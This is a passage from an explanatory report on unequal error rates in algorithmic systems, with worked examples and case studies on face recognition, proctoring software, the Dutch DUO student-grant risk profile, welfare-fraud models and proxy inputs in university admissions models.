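| Bias | The majority verdict differs from the best possible prediction | A richer model |
| Variance | Single models depart from the majority verdict because they learned from different samples | More training data |

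The common cut-off of 60 produces bias, because one cut-off is too simple to fit both groups. The shaky dropout estimate produces variance. The gap between the two groups' error rates is the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

For yes-or-no predictions, variance sometimes lowers the error, because a prediction that differs from the majority prediction can be right when the majority is wrong, and the formula counts those cases as negative. If the noise differs between groups, an institution can equalise the error rates only by measuring something new or by accepting worse predictions than its inputs allow.

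A more complex model can also increase errors. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, bias fell but variance rose, because each model had fewer records to learn from. Errors increased in both groups.

Researchers can estimate what more data would achieve by training a model on samples of increasing size and fitting a curve to each group's error, of the form α*n*^(−β) + δ. The first term shrinks as the number of records *n* grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In an invented example, α is 1.2, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.18 for both groups. Group A, with 900 records, has an error of 0.18 + 1.2/√900, or 22%. Group B, with 100 records, has an error of 30%, and 800 more records would close the gap. But if δ were 0.24 for group B, a gap of 6 points would remain even with unlimited data for both groups.

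Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error was higher for female authors (0.358) than for male authors (0.224). Their estimates suggest that adding more reviews of books by authors of the less represented sex could eliminate the entire gap.

Another model used 32,561 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But according to the fitted curves, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data, as would a gap of about 8 points in false positive rates. The problem was worst among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. This may be because the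 inputs explain men's pay better than women's in those jobs. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

A small group doesn't always have the highest error. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, rather than for White patients, who made up 70.8%. A study of essay scoring, described in a later section, likewise found that groups' shares of the training data did not explain the gap between them. Counting each group's records can therefore show an institution where to look for a problem, but it has to measure the errors to confirm one.

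### Face recognition

Face analysis is the best-known case of unequal errors being blamed on scarce data. It includes detection (finding whether an image contains a face), classification (estimating a trait such as sex or age), and recognition (checking whether two photographs show the same person). Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that classify sex and found them most accurate for lighter-skinned men and least accurate for darker-skinned women. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, those results prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to start measuring differences between groups in face recognition.

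In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but finds that they generally still have error rates that differ between demographic groups. The differences are much larger for false positives, which are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young. One algorithm produced a false positive in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and in about 1 in 72 comparisons between Nigerian women over 65.

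Rates far smaller than that can still matter when software searches a large database, because each stored photograph is another chance of a false match. In an example from the same slides, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. A search for someone who isn't in the database then produces about 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches if the person is a woman and 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008 if the person is a man. The search for a woman produces 25 times as many false matches, even though the database holds fewer women.

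The size of the disparity between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST estimates that one product is about 60 times as likely to falsely match two West African women as two Eastern European women, while for another product the ratio is about 4. NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms for searching databases were also among the most accurate, so a buyer does not have to give up accuracy to get more equal results.

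NIST attributes the differences in false positives to developers who neither use diverse training photographs nor train their algorithms to equalise error rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that under-representing a group in the training photographs can shift its similarity scores relative to another group's. A system usually applies one fixed threshold to those scores, so a group whose scores run high will get more false matches, much as A's cut-off harmed group B. This explanation is plausible, but NIST tests finished algorithms, so its tests can't show how much adding photographs would narrow a gap.

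False negatives often have a different cause. A camera may underexpose dark skin or capture a very tall person at an odd angle, so the picture lacks some of the information. This is noise in Chen and colleagues' terms, and better lighting or a better camera would help more than a larger training set.

### Tests of police systems

British police use face recognition to search custody photographs for unidentified suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind these searches, made by the company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference database of about 180,000 custody images, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences appeared once the laboratory set thresholds:

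| Volunteers | Searches that found the right person (threshold 0.9) | Searches for someone not in the database that gave a false match (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 98% | 4.0% |
| Black | 87% | 5.5% |

The false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The database was balanced, so these gaps can't come from having more Black women available to match. The rate for white people is based on about one false match, so the exact ratio between the groups is very uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

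The two columns come from different thresholds, but together they suggest that the software has different faults with Asian and Black faces. Asian volunteers had more correct matches and more false ones than white volunteers, which would happen if the software gave higher scores to Asian faces in general. A stricter threshold for them would remove much of that difference. Black volunteers had more false matches and fewer correct ones than white volunteers. Changing the threshold can't fix both problems, so the software seems to be worse at telling Black faces apart.

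A false match in such a search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that were tied to mistaken face recognition.

Part of the British problem was old software. Police were using Cognitec's version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and the company told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that forces successfully lobbied against a measure that addressed it, complaining that the measure gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the planned replacement, an Idemia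 algorithm, reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups.

When errors are rare, a finding of "no significant variation" between groups is only weak evidence that they face equal risk. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examines software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50, where false alerts differed significantly between groups. At 55, only three of the 401 volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a test watchlist of 180,000 faces: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. If every volunteer had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the three was white would still have been about one in five, so the test neither establishes bias nor rules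 it out. A higher threshold does reduce false alerts for every group, and at 55 the software still recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist.

Figures from real deployments have the same problem. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system in 2024–25 were correct. That is a good overall result, but ten false alerts are too few to reliably compare error rates between ethnic groups.

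### Exam proctoring

Universities had a related problem when they moved exams online during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many bought proctoring software, which films students at home and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. The software relies on face detection, and if it loses a student's face, it may report that the student has left.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined Respondus Monitor, a widely used product, at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The researchers collected the reports that instructors received on 357 students, from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses. Two raters used photographs to sort the students into six skin tone categories, but they chose the same category only 47% of the time, so the team merged the six categories into three.

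| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of any kind | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for being missing from the frame | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time under a flag | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin were also more likely to get a medium or high "priority score", which instructors use to decide whose recording to review. Women with darker skin had the worst results on most measures, although there were only 24 of them.

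The researchers then looked for innocent explanations in the 298 recordings that were still available. They found possible cheating in 12, none of them by a Black student. The software had given eight of those 12 students a low priority score, so it was also little help in detecting cheating. Students of every skin tone moved about, covered their faces and had noisy rooms at similar rates. Students with darker skin had slightly more internet interruptions, but these were rare.

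Lighting is harder to rule out as a cause, because students with medium and darker skin more often had the light behind or beside them, which interferes with face detection. The difference was small, and Yoder-Himes and colleagues doubt that it explains such large gaps. They suspect that the vendor trained the software on too few dark-skinned faces, especially women's, but they had no access to its training data. The study therefore shows unequal results but doesn't show that a shortage of examples caused them. The darkest group had only 41 students, so a few people with dozens of flags could have raised its average considerably. The study did not follow what instructors did with the flags, and the university's records list only three reported cheating cases in which the software supplied supporting evidence.

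*Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) also found that remote exam software flags students with some skin tones for cheating more readily than others. Vendors have recommended that students with darker skin use extra lighting. This may well help, but it gives those students more work and reminds them just before an exam that the software treats them differently. A student quoted in Downes.ca's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* complained of having to "collect all the light God has to offer".

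### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, had to use the anti-cheating software Proctorio at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21. It sometimes failed to find her face and threw her out of exams with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The university denied that the software discriminated and suggested that an unstable internet connection was a better explanation. It had little evidence of its own. In answer to a parliamentary question, the Dutch education minister explained that the university had relied on a confidential study from the vendor (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)*, 2022).

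Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group. In December 2022 the Institute held that she had shown enough to raise a suspicion of discrimination. She was the first to do so in a case about an algorithm before the Institute. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated, as Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* reports.

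In its final ruling, on 17 October 2023, the Institute concluded that the software had not discriminated against her and accepted that her internet connection and glasses could account for the problems. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023), the Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for bias beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had trusted the information Proctorio gave it. But the Institute found that the university had discriminated against her in handling her complaint, which it had left untouched for seven months. The same article reports that the university apologised, promised to review its complaints procedures and said it would reconsider whether remote exams were wise. The ruling is not binding, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating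 software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023).

VU Amsterdam's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case". That wording matters because a tool can fail one group far more often even when each failure has another possible explanation. In the Louisville figures, which concern a different product, the software lost the faces of students with darker skin for 22% of the exam and those of students with lighter skin for 8%. If the 8% reflects slouching, glasses and bad connections, which affect everybody, then about a third of the failures in the darker-skinned group also have these causes, but nobody can tell which ones from a single student's log.

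*Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), by the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, presents the case as an example of how hard it is to prove algorithmic discrimination. A comparison of detection failures by skin tone across many of the university's exams would have been stronger evidence, but Pocornie had only her own records, and the university had bought the software without making that comparison.

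## Training data shaped by the institution's own past choices

Collecting more records helps a group that has too few, provided the new records represent the group accurately. Often they don't, because the institution sees outcomes only for the cases it selected, a problem called selective labels. A university lacks results for the applicants it rejected, and a welfare office knows about fraud only in the files it checked. A model trained on such records learns the institution's past choices as well as facts about people.

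### Outcomes that nobody saw

Suppose 100 people with school marks below 60 apply to a university each year, and 48 of them would graduate if admitted. Admissions officers interview all 100 and admit the 20 who impress them most, of whom 16 graduate. The officers don't record their impressions, so the university's records show only that 80% of admitted students with low marks graduated. A model trained on these records will give every applicant with low marks an 80% chance of graduating, although only 48% would graduate if admitted.

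Ten years of such records contain 200 students, of whom 160 graduated, so the estimated graduation rate is still 80%. The larger sample cuts the standard error from 9 percentage points to 3, which makes the university more confident in the estimate without making it correct.

The distortion can favor the group that the officers treated badly. Suppose they admit 60 of 100 applicants with low marks from group A, of whom 36 graduate, but only 20 of 100 equally able applicants from group B, of whom 16 graduate. The recorded graduation rate is 60% for A and 80% for B, because B's applicants had to be more impressive to get in. A model trained on these records with group as an input would overrate applicants from B. If the university relied on it to admit more of them, those students would do worse than predicted, and someone might take that as proof that the officers had been right to admit so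 few.

Some institutions don't record outcomes even for the people they select. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, whose staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The service had about 497,000 records from five years, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. But it doesn't record whom a search leaves out, and it doesn't systematically find out what happens to people after they are shortlisted. The records therefore can't show whether the people its searches miss would have done the jobs as well as those it shortlisted.

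### How checks produce their own evidence

In a welfare office, selective labels usually count against the people the office checks most. For example, two districts, North and South, might each have 1,000 claimants and errors in 5% of claims. The office checks 800 randomly chosen files in North and 200 in South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 50 | 50 |
| Files checked at random | 800 | 200 |
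| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Error rate if unchecked files count as clean | 4% | 1% |
| Error rate among checked files | 5% | 5% |

An office can easily count unchecked files as clean by accident. Its database may have a field for errors found, which is empty for most claimants, and the software treats an empty field as "no error". A model trained on that field learns to predict an error rate four times as high in North as in South. Another year of checks in the same proportions gives 80 recorded errors among 2,000 files in North and 20 among 2,000 in South, so the rates stay at 4% and 1%.

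Training on the checked files alone gives the right answer here only because staff chose those files at random. If staff in South had followed up tips instead, their 200 checks might have found 30 of the district's 50 errors. South's error rate among checked files would then be 15%, three times North's, even though claimants in both districts make errors equally often.

Now suppose the office retrains the model every year on the latest records, counting unchecked files as clean, and moves 100 checks to whichever district scores higher:

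| Year | Checks in North | Checks in South | Recorded rate in North | Recorded rate in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

This is a feedback loop in which the model's scores determine where staff look, and the next scores are based on what they find. By the third year, no record from South could correct the model. Starting with 510 checks in North and 490 in South would lead to the same result a few years later. If the office instead divided its checks in proportion to the recorded rates, it would keep sending 800 to North and 200 to South, and the original imbalance would never disappear.

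Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same problem in policing. If the police give extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood with average crime, they record more crime there than elsewhere, and predictions based on those figures can amplify the difference.

The office can avoid the loop if it checks some files at random in every district and records each file's chance of being selected. Dividing the number of errors found by that chance gives 40/0.8 = 50 in North and 10/0.2 = 50 in South, which are the true numbers. The method fails if a district's files have no chance of being checked.

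### Checks on Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Some students claim the larger grant while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the agency that pays the grants, the Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

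DUO's tool was a hand-made risk profile, not a trained model. DUO later commissioned a study of it from the non-profit foundation Algorithm Audit. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depended on the type of education and was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R2 came from a table that combined age with distance from the parents' address, and was generally higher for students who were younger or lived closer. R3 depended on differences between ages in two sets of official records and on how long the student had lived away from home. If R2 and R3 added up to 100 for each of two students, the one in basic vocational training scored 120 and the one at a research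 university scored 80.

Officials had chosen the criteria in a pilot that began in 2009, using experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. In 2010 DUO set the weights with data on 934 students, but no surviving document explains how it picked those students. If investigators had picked them because they looked suspicious, those suspicions would have influenced every later score through the weights. Algorithm Audit warns of this risk but could not establish whether the students were picked this way.

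DUO never retrained the profile, so its software didn't create a feedback loop like the one between North and South. But DUO judged the profile by checks that the profile had helped select, and by that measure the process worked very well. Targeted checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, while random samples found it in 3.6% in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017.

However, an agency can have a high success rate and still miss most of the misuse. If 3.6% of the 248,650 students with the grant in early 2014 were misusing it, that would be about 9,000 students, of whom DUO recorded 1,240. The random sample had only 387 students, so the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 14,000, but even at the low end, DUO found less than a third.

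The success rate also doesn't show which criteria were useful. Algorithm Audit explains that only random checks can do that, because the students DUO selected may not resemble the rest. In the two random samples, age had no clear link to misuse, type of education had one in 2014 but not in 2017, and some categories of distance had a consistent link. In a 2024 written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that type of education had not been a justified criterion.

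### Migration background at each stage

The matter became public in June 2023, after lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in these cases had a migration background. DUO first responded, correctly, that the algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, and the education minister passed this response on in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Studiefinanciering* (2023). DUO had re-examined the profile after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, but it seems to have checked only for direct discrimination. It had no data on students' migration background, so it could not have measured an indirect effect without help.

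Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used group totals that the national statistics office supplied in May 2024 to follow the students of 2014 through the process. Here, a student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
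| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Check found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO recorded misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to face a check. Based on the totals, about 3.2% of students with a non-European background were checked, compared with about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

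Type of education and distance explain the difference in ratings. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational training but 13.2% of those at research universities, and they more often lived near their parents. Age had the opposite effect, since they were older on average and the profile treated older students as less risky, but it didn't offset the effects of education and distance.

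The gap widened further when DUO's staff chose by hand whom to check, working through regional lists roughly from the highest score down. Their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, although this was already part of the score. Students in the same postcode area as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average. The staff also skipped student houses, because checks there in 2013 had been difficult and had found little misuse. They could see students' names. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials, but it did not investigate how the gap at this stage arose.

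The 2019 figures are even stronger evidence that the manual stage contributed to the disparity. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely), but 3.6 times as likely to be checked. They got fewer high-risk ratings mainly because the profile lacked the addresses of many migrants' parents and put those students in an "unknown" category.

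DUO's findings of misuse are only a limited defence of its checks. The 2014 totals imply that about 60% of checks on students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, against 17% for everyone else. (The combined rate is 44%, somewhat above the 38.9% in the first report, whose counts differ.) Staff had not chosen the students in the two groups at random, so these rates can't be applied to the students nobody checked. The findings themselves are also open to doubt, because Cursor describes some of the evidence as extremely weak and carelessly obtained, and DUO lost a quarter of the cases that went to court.

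The random sample is also too small to answer the question. If it mirrored the population, about 85 of its 387 students had a non-European background. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, there would be about three cases among them, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. Algorithm Audit concludes that the data cannot show whether these students misused the grant more often. But they were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to face a check that found nothing, an unequal burden whatever the true misuse rates were.

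### Refunds and compensation

In June 2023 the minister told DUO to select students only at random until further notice, according to an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2023). The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view, saying the criteria rested on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, according to the legal information service DataGuidance.

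The state is now repaying all the fines and reclaimed grants. In April 2026 the minister, Rianne Letschert, also accepted liability for the harm and announced compensation. According to Cursor, about 10,000 students whom DUO fined or ordered to repay can receive €2,000 each, and another 12,000 who were visited but faced no financial consequences can receive €500. Those who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment. The government has set aside €80 million, half of it for running the scheme, and expects that the work may last until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the discrimination made the evidence against them unlawful.

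Random selection is fairer but much less efficient. At a misuse rate of 3.6%, DUO would have needed about 34,000 random checks to find the 1,240 cases it found with 2,810 targeted checks. Algorithm Audit doesn't rule out a future profile, but recommends a larger random sample first, so that DUO can test each criterion. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism went further and advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, citing DUO as an example, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

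### Models that learned from earlier cases

Unlike DUO's profile, the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits learned from past applications that the authority had marked as correct or incorrect. Staff then examined the new applications with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which did not determine entitlement because foreigners who live legally in the Netherlands can also receive the benefit. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

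A model that uses nationality as an input can easily turn uneven checking into a rule about foreigners. If officials check foreign parents' claims more closely, those parents are in the same position as North in the earlier example. The childcare model did use nationality, but it is less clear how far uneven checking affected the childcare data.

The tax authority demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or missing documents. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority's anti-fraud work hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder than parents of Dutch origin, according to TU/e's research report *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). The model can't account for all of this difference, because the authority's fraud teams also investigated parents in groups, through the childcare agencies they used. Compensation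 is still under way, and a government letter to the Tweede Kamer describes payments of up to €10,000 to the children of affected families.

Rotterdam's model for welfare fraud is a clearer case of selective labels. The city trained it on 12,707 people it had already investigated, so the data included no outcomes for anyone else. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated people near the top. The model used 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and much of its training data, and published their analysis in March 2023.

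The reporters changed inputs and compared the scores, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. Specialists they consulted thought the predictions were little better than chance. Rotterdam had by then stopped using the model, after the city's own audit office warned in 2021 that it could produce biased results. The city gave the reporters far more access than other authorities did. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer welfare model. Judges in The Hague had already ended the national government's earlier fraud-detection system, SyRI, by ruling it unlawful in 2020, as Galdón-Clavell notes.

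Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to decide which claims to investigate from parents who stay at home with a sick child. It also investigated some claims at random, which allowed a rare comparison with the model's choices. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed both groups of claims investigated in 2017 and reported in November 2024 that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency said its system complied with the law and refused to release details, arguing that they would help people cheat.

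In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions tested a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that the department's internal analysis found significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race or sex. The department said the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination and that a person always makes the final decision. Human review offers limited reassurance, since at DUO the gap between groups grew most when people chose from the list.

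## Inputs that stand in for group membership or measure groups unequally

In 2014 DUO's risk profile rated students with a migration background high-risk more often than other students, although migration background was not one of its inputs. Leaving a group variable out of a model rarely removes a disparity, because the other inputs carry some of the same information. Some inputs also measure one group less accurately than another, and deleting the group variable can make that problem worse.

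### What happens when a university deletes the group variable

Suppose students from group B graduate 10 percentage points less often than students from group A with the same marks. A model that uses marks and group to predict graduation will score B 10 points lower at equal marks. The university then replaces group with postcode and retrains the model. A fifth of applicants belong to B, and 80% of B but only 20% of A live in the east of the city, so B makes up half of eastern applicants and 6% of western ones. At equal marks, eastern students graduate 4.4 points less often than western students (10 × (0.50 − 0.06)), so the retrained model scores every eastern applicant, including those from A, 4.4 points lower than a western applicant with the same marks. The average gap between A and B at equal marks falls from 10 points to 2.6 but doesn't disappear, because a larger share of B lives in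 the east.

A single postcode is a weak clue to group membership, but models often have dozens of inputs, which can reveal more in combination. Suppose that living in a certain area, attending a certain school and receiving a fee waiver are each three times as common in B as in A. The odds that an applicant belongs to B start at 1 to 4. Each fact multiplies them by three, so for someone with all three the odds are 27 to 4, or 87%. This assumes the facts are unrelated within each group. If they overlap, they reveal less. In The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021), Iris Palmer, who has written a guide to these systems for universities, says algorithms can predict race from combinations such as zip code, high school name and family income, so removing race doesn't necessarily help. Hiring games, which a later section describes,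 can also disadvantage groups without any demographic inputs.

The standard check is to train a second model to predict group membership from the remaining inputs, then test it on people it has not seen. Accuracy is a poor measure because if 80% of people belong to group A, guessing "A" for everybody would be right 80% of the time. A better measure is how often the model rates a random member of B as more likely to belong to B than a random member of A. This happens half the time if the inputs contain no information about group membership, and always if they identify the group completely.

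The check measures what the inputs could reveal about group membership, which may be more than the scoring model uses. An input that identifies B perfectly but has no link to graduation will get almost no weight. A university that finds revealing inputs still has to compare scores across groups, and it shouldn't delete an input just because that input fails the check.

### One input, three faults

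An input such as a postcode can reveal which group a person belongs to. An input can also measure the same ability less well in one group than in another, and a model may lack an input that matters more for one group. Advanced high school courses can involve all three faults.

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, are well prepared for university. At schools that offer advanced courses, 80% of well-prepared students and 20% of the others take at least three. Every applicant in group A attended such a school, but half of those in group B attended schools that offer no advanced courses.

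| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Well prepared, took three or more courses | 40 | 20 |
| Well prepared, took fewer | 10 | 30 |
| Less prepared, took three or more | 10 | 5 |
| Less prepared, took fewer | 40 | 45 |

A tool that predicts an applicant is well prepared only if they took three or more courses misses 20% of the well-prepared applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B. In both groups, 80% of applicants who took the courses are well prepared, but not taking them is much weaker evidence of poor preparation in group B.

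The missing input is whether the applicant's school offers the courses. Among applicants who took fewer than three, 20% are well prepared if their school offered the courses, compared with 50% if it didn't. Leaving this input out does not disadvantage A, whose schools all offer the courses. But adding it also identifies anyone from a school without the courses as a member of B. A university that removed every input that reveals group membership would therefore remove the one that corrects the unequal measurement.

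Jaquette and Salazar (2026) use the term "racialized inputs" for inputs that are correlated with race because disadvantaged groups have historically been excluded from them. They study the search filters that American colleges use when they buy lists of prospective students. A racialized input used as a filter can affect which students hear from a college before anyone has applied.

Test scores may also measure groups unequally. According to Education Week (2024), a low score on the ACT or SAT, the two main American admissions tests, can be a less accurate sign that a student will not earn a degree if that student is Black or Hispanic. Its report draws on *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on a national sample to predict which students would earn a bachelor's degree. Among students who did earn one, the models were more likely to predict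 failure for those who were Black or Hispanic.

Gándara and colleagues mention missing inputs as one possible cause, along with errors in the data and too few examples of successful minority students. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* suggests that the missing inputs include campus climate and family support, which may matter especially to minority students. Models often leave these out because nobody collected the data. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with records that lack this information.

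### Why removal sometimes changes nothing

The effect of deleting a group variable depends on how much information it adds to the other inputs. At one large American research university, such variables added almost nothing. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used the records of 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students to predict who would not return a year after starting. They trained each model with and without four group variables: gender, minority status, high financial need, and being the first in the family to attend college. They tested the models on students who entered in autumn 2018.

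Accuracy for online students was 75.8% with the group variables and 75.6% without them. For campus students it was 83.9% either way, barely better than the 83.1% a model would get by predicting that everyone returns. Both campus models missed 46% of the students who dropped out. Including the group variables didn't significantly change the gaps between groups either. On campus, the models performed unequally for all four pairs of groups, especially in the share of dropouts they identified.

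Proxies explain only part of this. Yu and colleagues ran the standard check, measuring how well the inputs predict group membership with an adjusted McFadden's R², which is about 0 when the inputs do not help and approaches 1 when they predict the group almost perfectly. Only gender was noticeably predictable, at 0.16 online and 0.19 on campus. The other reason is that all four group variables together predicted dropout very weakly, with an R² of 0.006, so they had little to add.

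Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour including them, because this slightly lowered the risk rankings of groups with higher dropout rates. Online students with high financial need moved down the risk list an average of 60 places out of 6,939, and those without it moved up about 105. Yu and colleagues describe this as a small compensation for disadvantage. But the model is meant to find students who need support, so a lower place on the list could keep a poor student from getting help. It would be an advantage only if the university held a high-risk score against the student.

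Bird and colleagues (2021) found much the same in a very different setting, Virginia's community colleges. Gándara and colleagues report that leaving out the group variables changed the performance of Bird's models by less than 1%.

### Why it sometimes changes a great deal

Lee, Harvey and colleagues got the opposite result with a model that ranks applicants, in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*. They used 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university, training the model on three years of applications and testing it on the 15,540 from 2022–23. The model predicted each applicant's chance of admission, and the top 20% formed a pool for admissions officers to read first.

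| Top-ranked pool | All inputs | Without race | Without race, sex, family background and other facts applicants can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| First-generation applicants | 27% | 26% | 11% |
| Actually admitted or put on the waiting list | 47% | 49% | 46% |

Under-represented minorities made up 16% of applicants. The figures imply that about 65% of them reached the top pool when the model used race and about 25% when it didn't. Removing race from the model raised the share for everyone else from 11% to 19%.

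Race mattered so much here because the model learned to predict the university's admissions decisions, made when the university could legally consider race. In the test year, 51% of the applicants the university admitted were from under-represented minorities. Race therefore helped to predict admission even after the model had taken grades, scores and activities into account, and the remaining inputs could not replace it. In Yu's data, by contrast, the outcome to be predicted was whether a student returned, which admissions officers did not decide.

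When Lee and colleagues removed race, the average test score in the top pool rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. This supports their claim that removing race brought little academic gain, but only for applicants who submitted scores. They also didn't track anyone's results at university.

Removing race also made individual rankings less stable. Lee and colleagues retrained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. When the models used race, 9% of applicants landed in the top pool almost every time, and for 31% the result depended on the sample. Without race, those shares were 5% and 42%.

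### Admissions models with and without test scores

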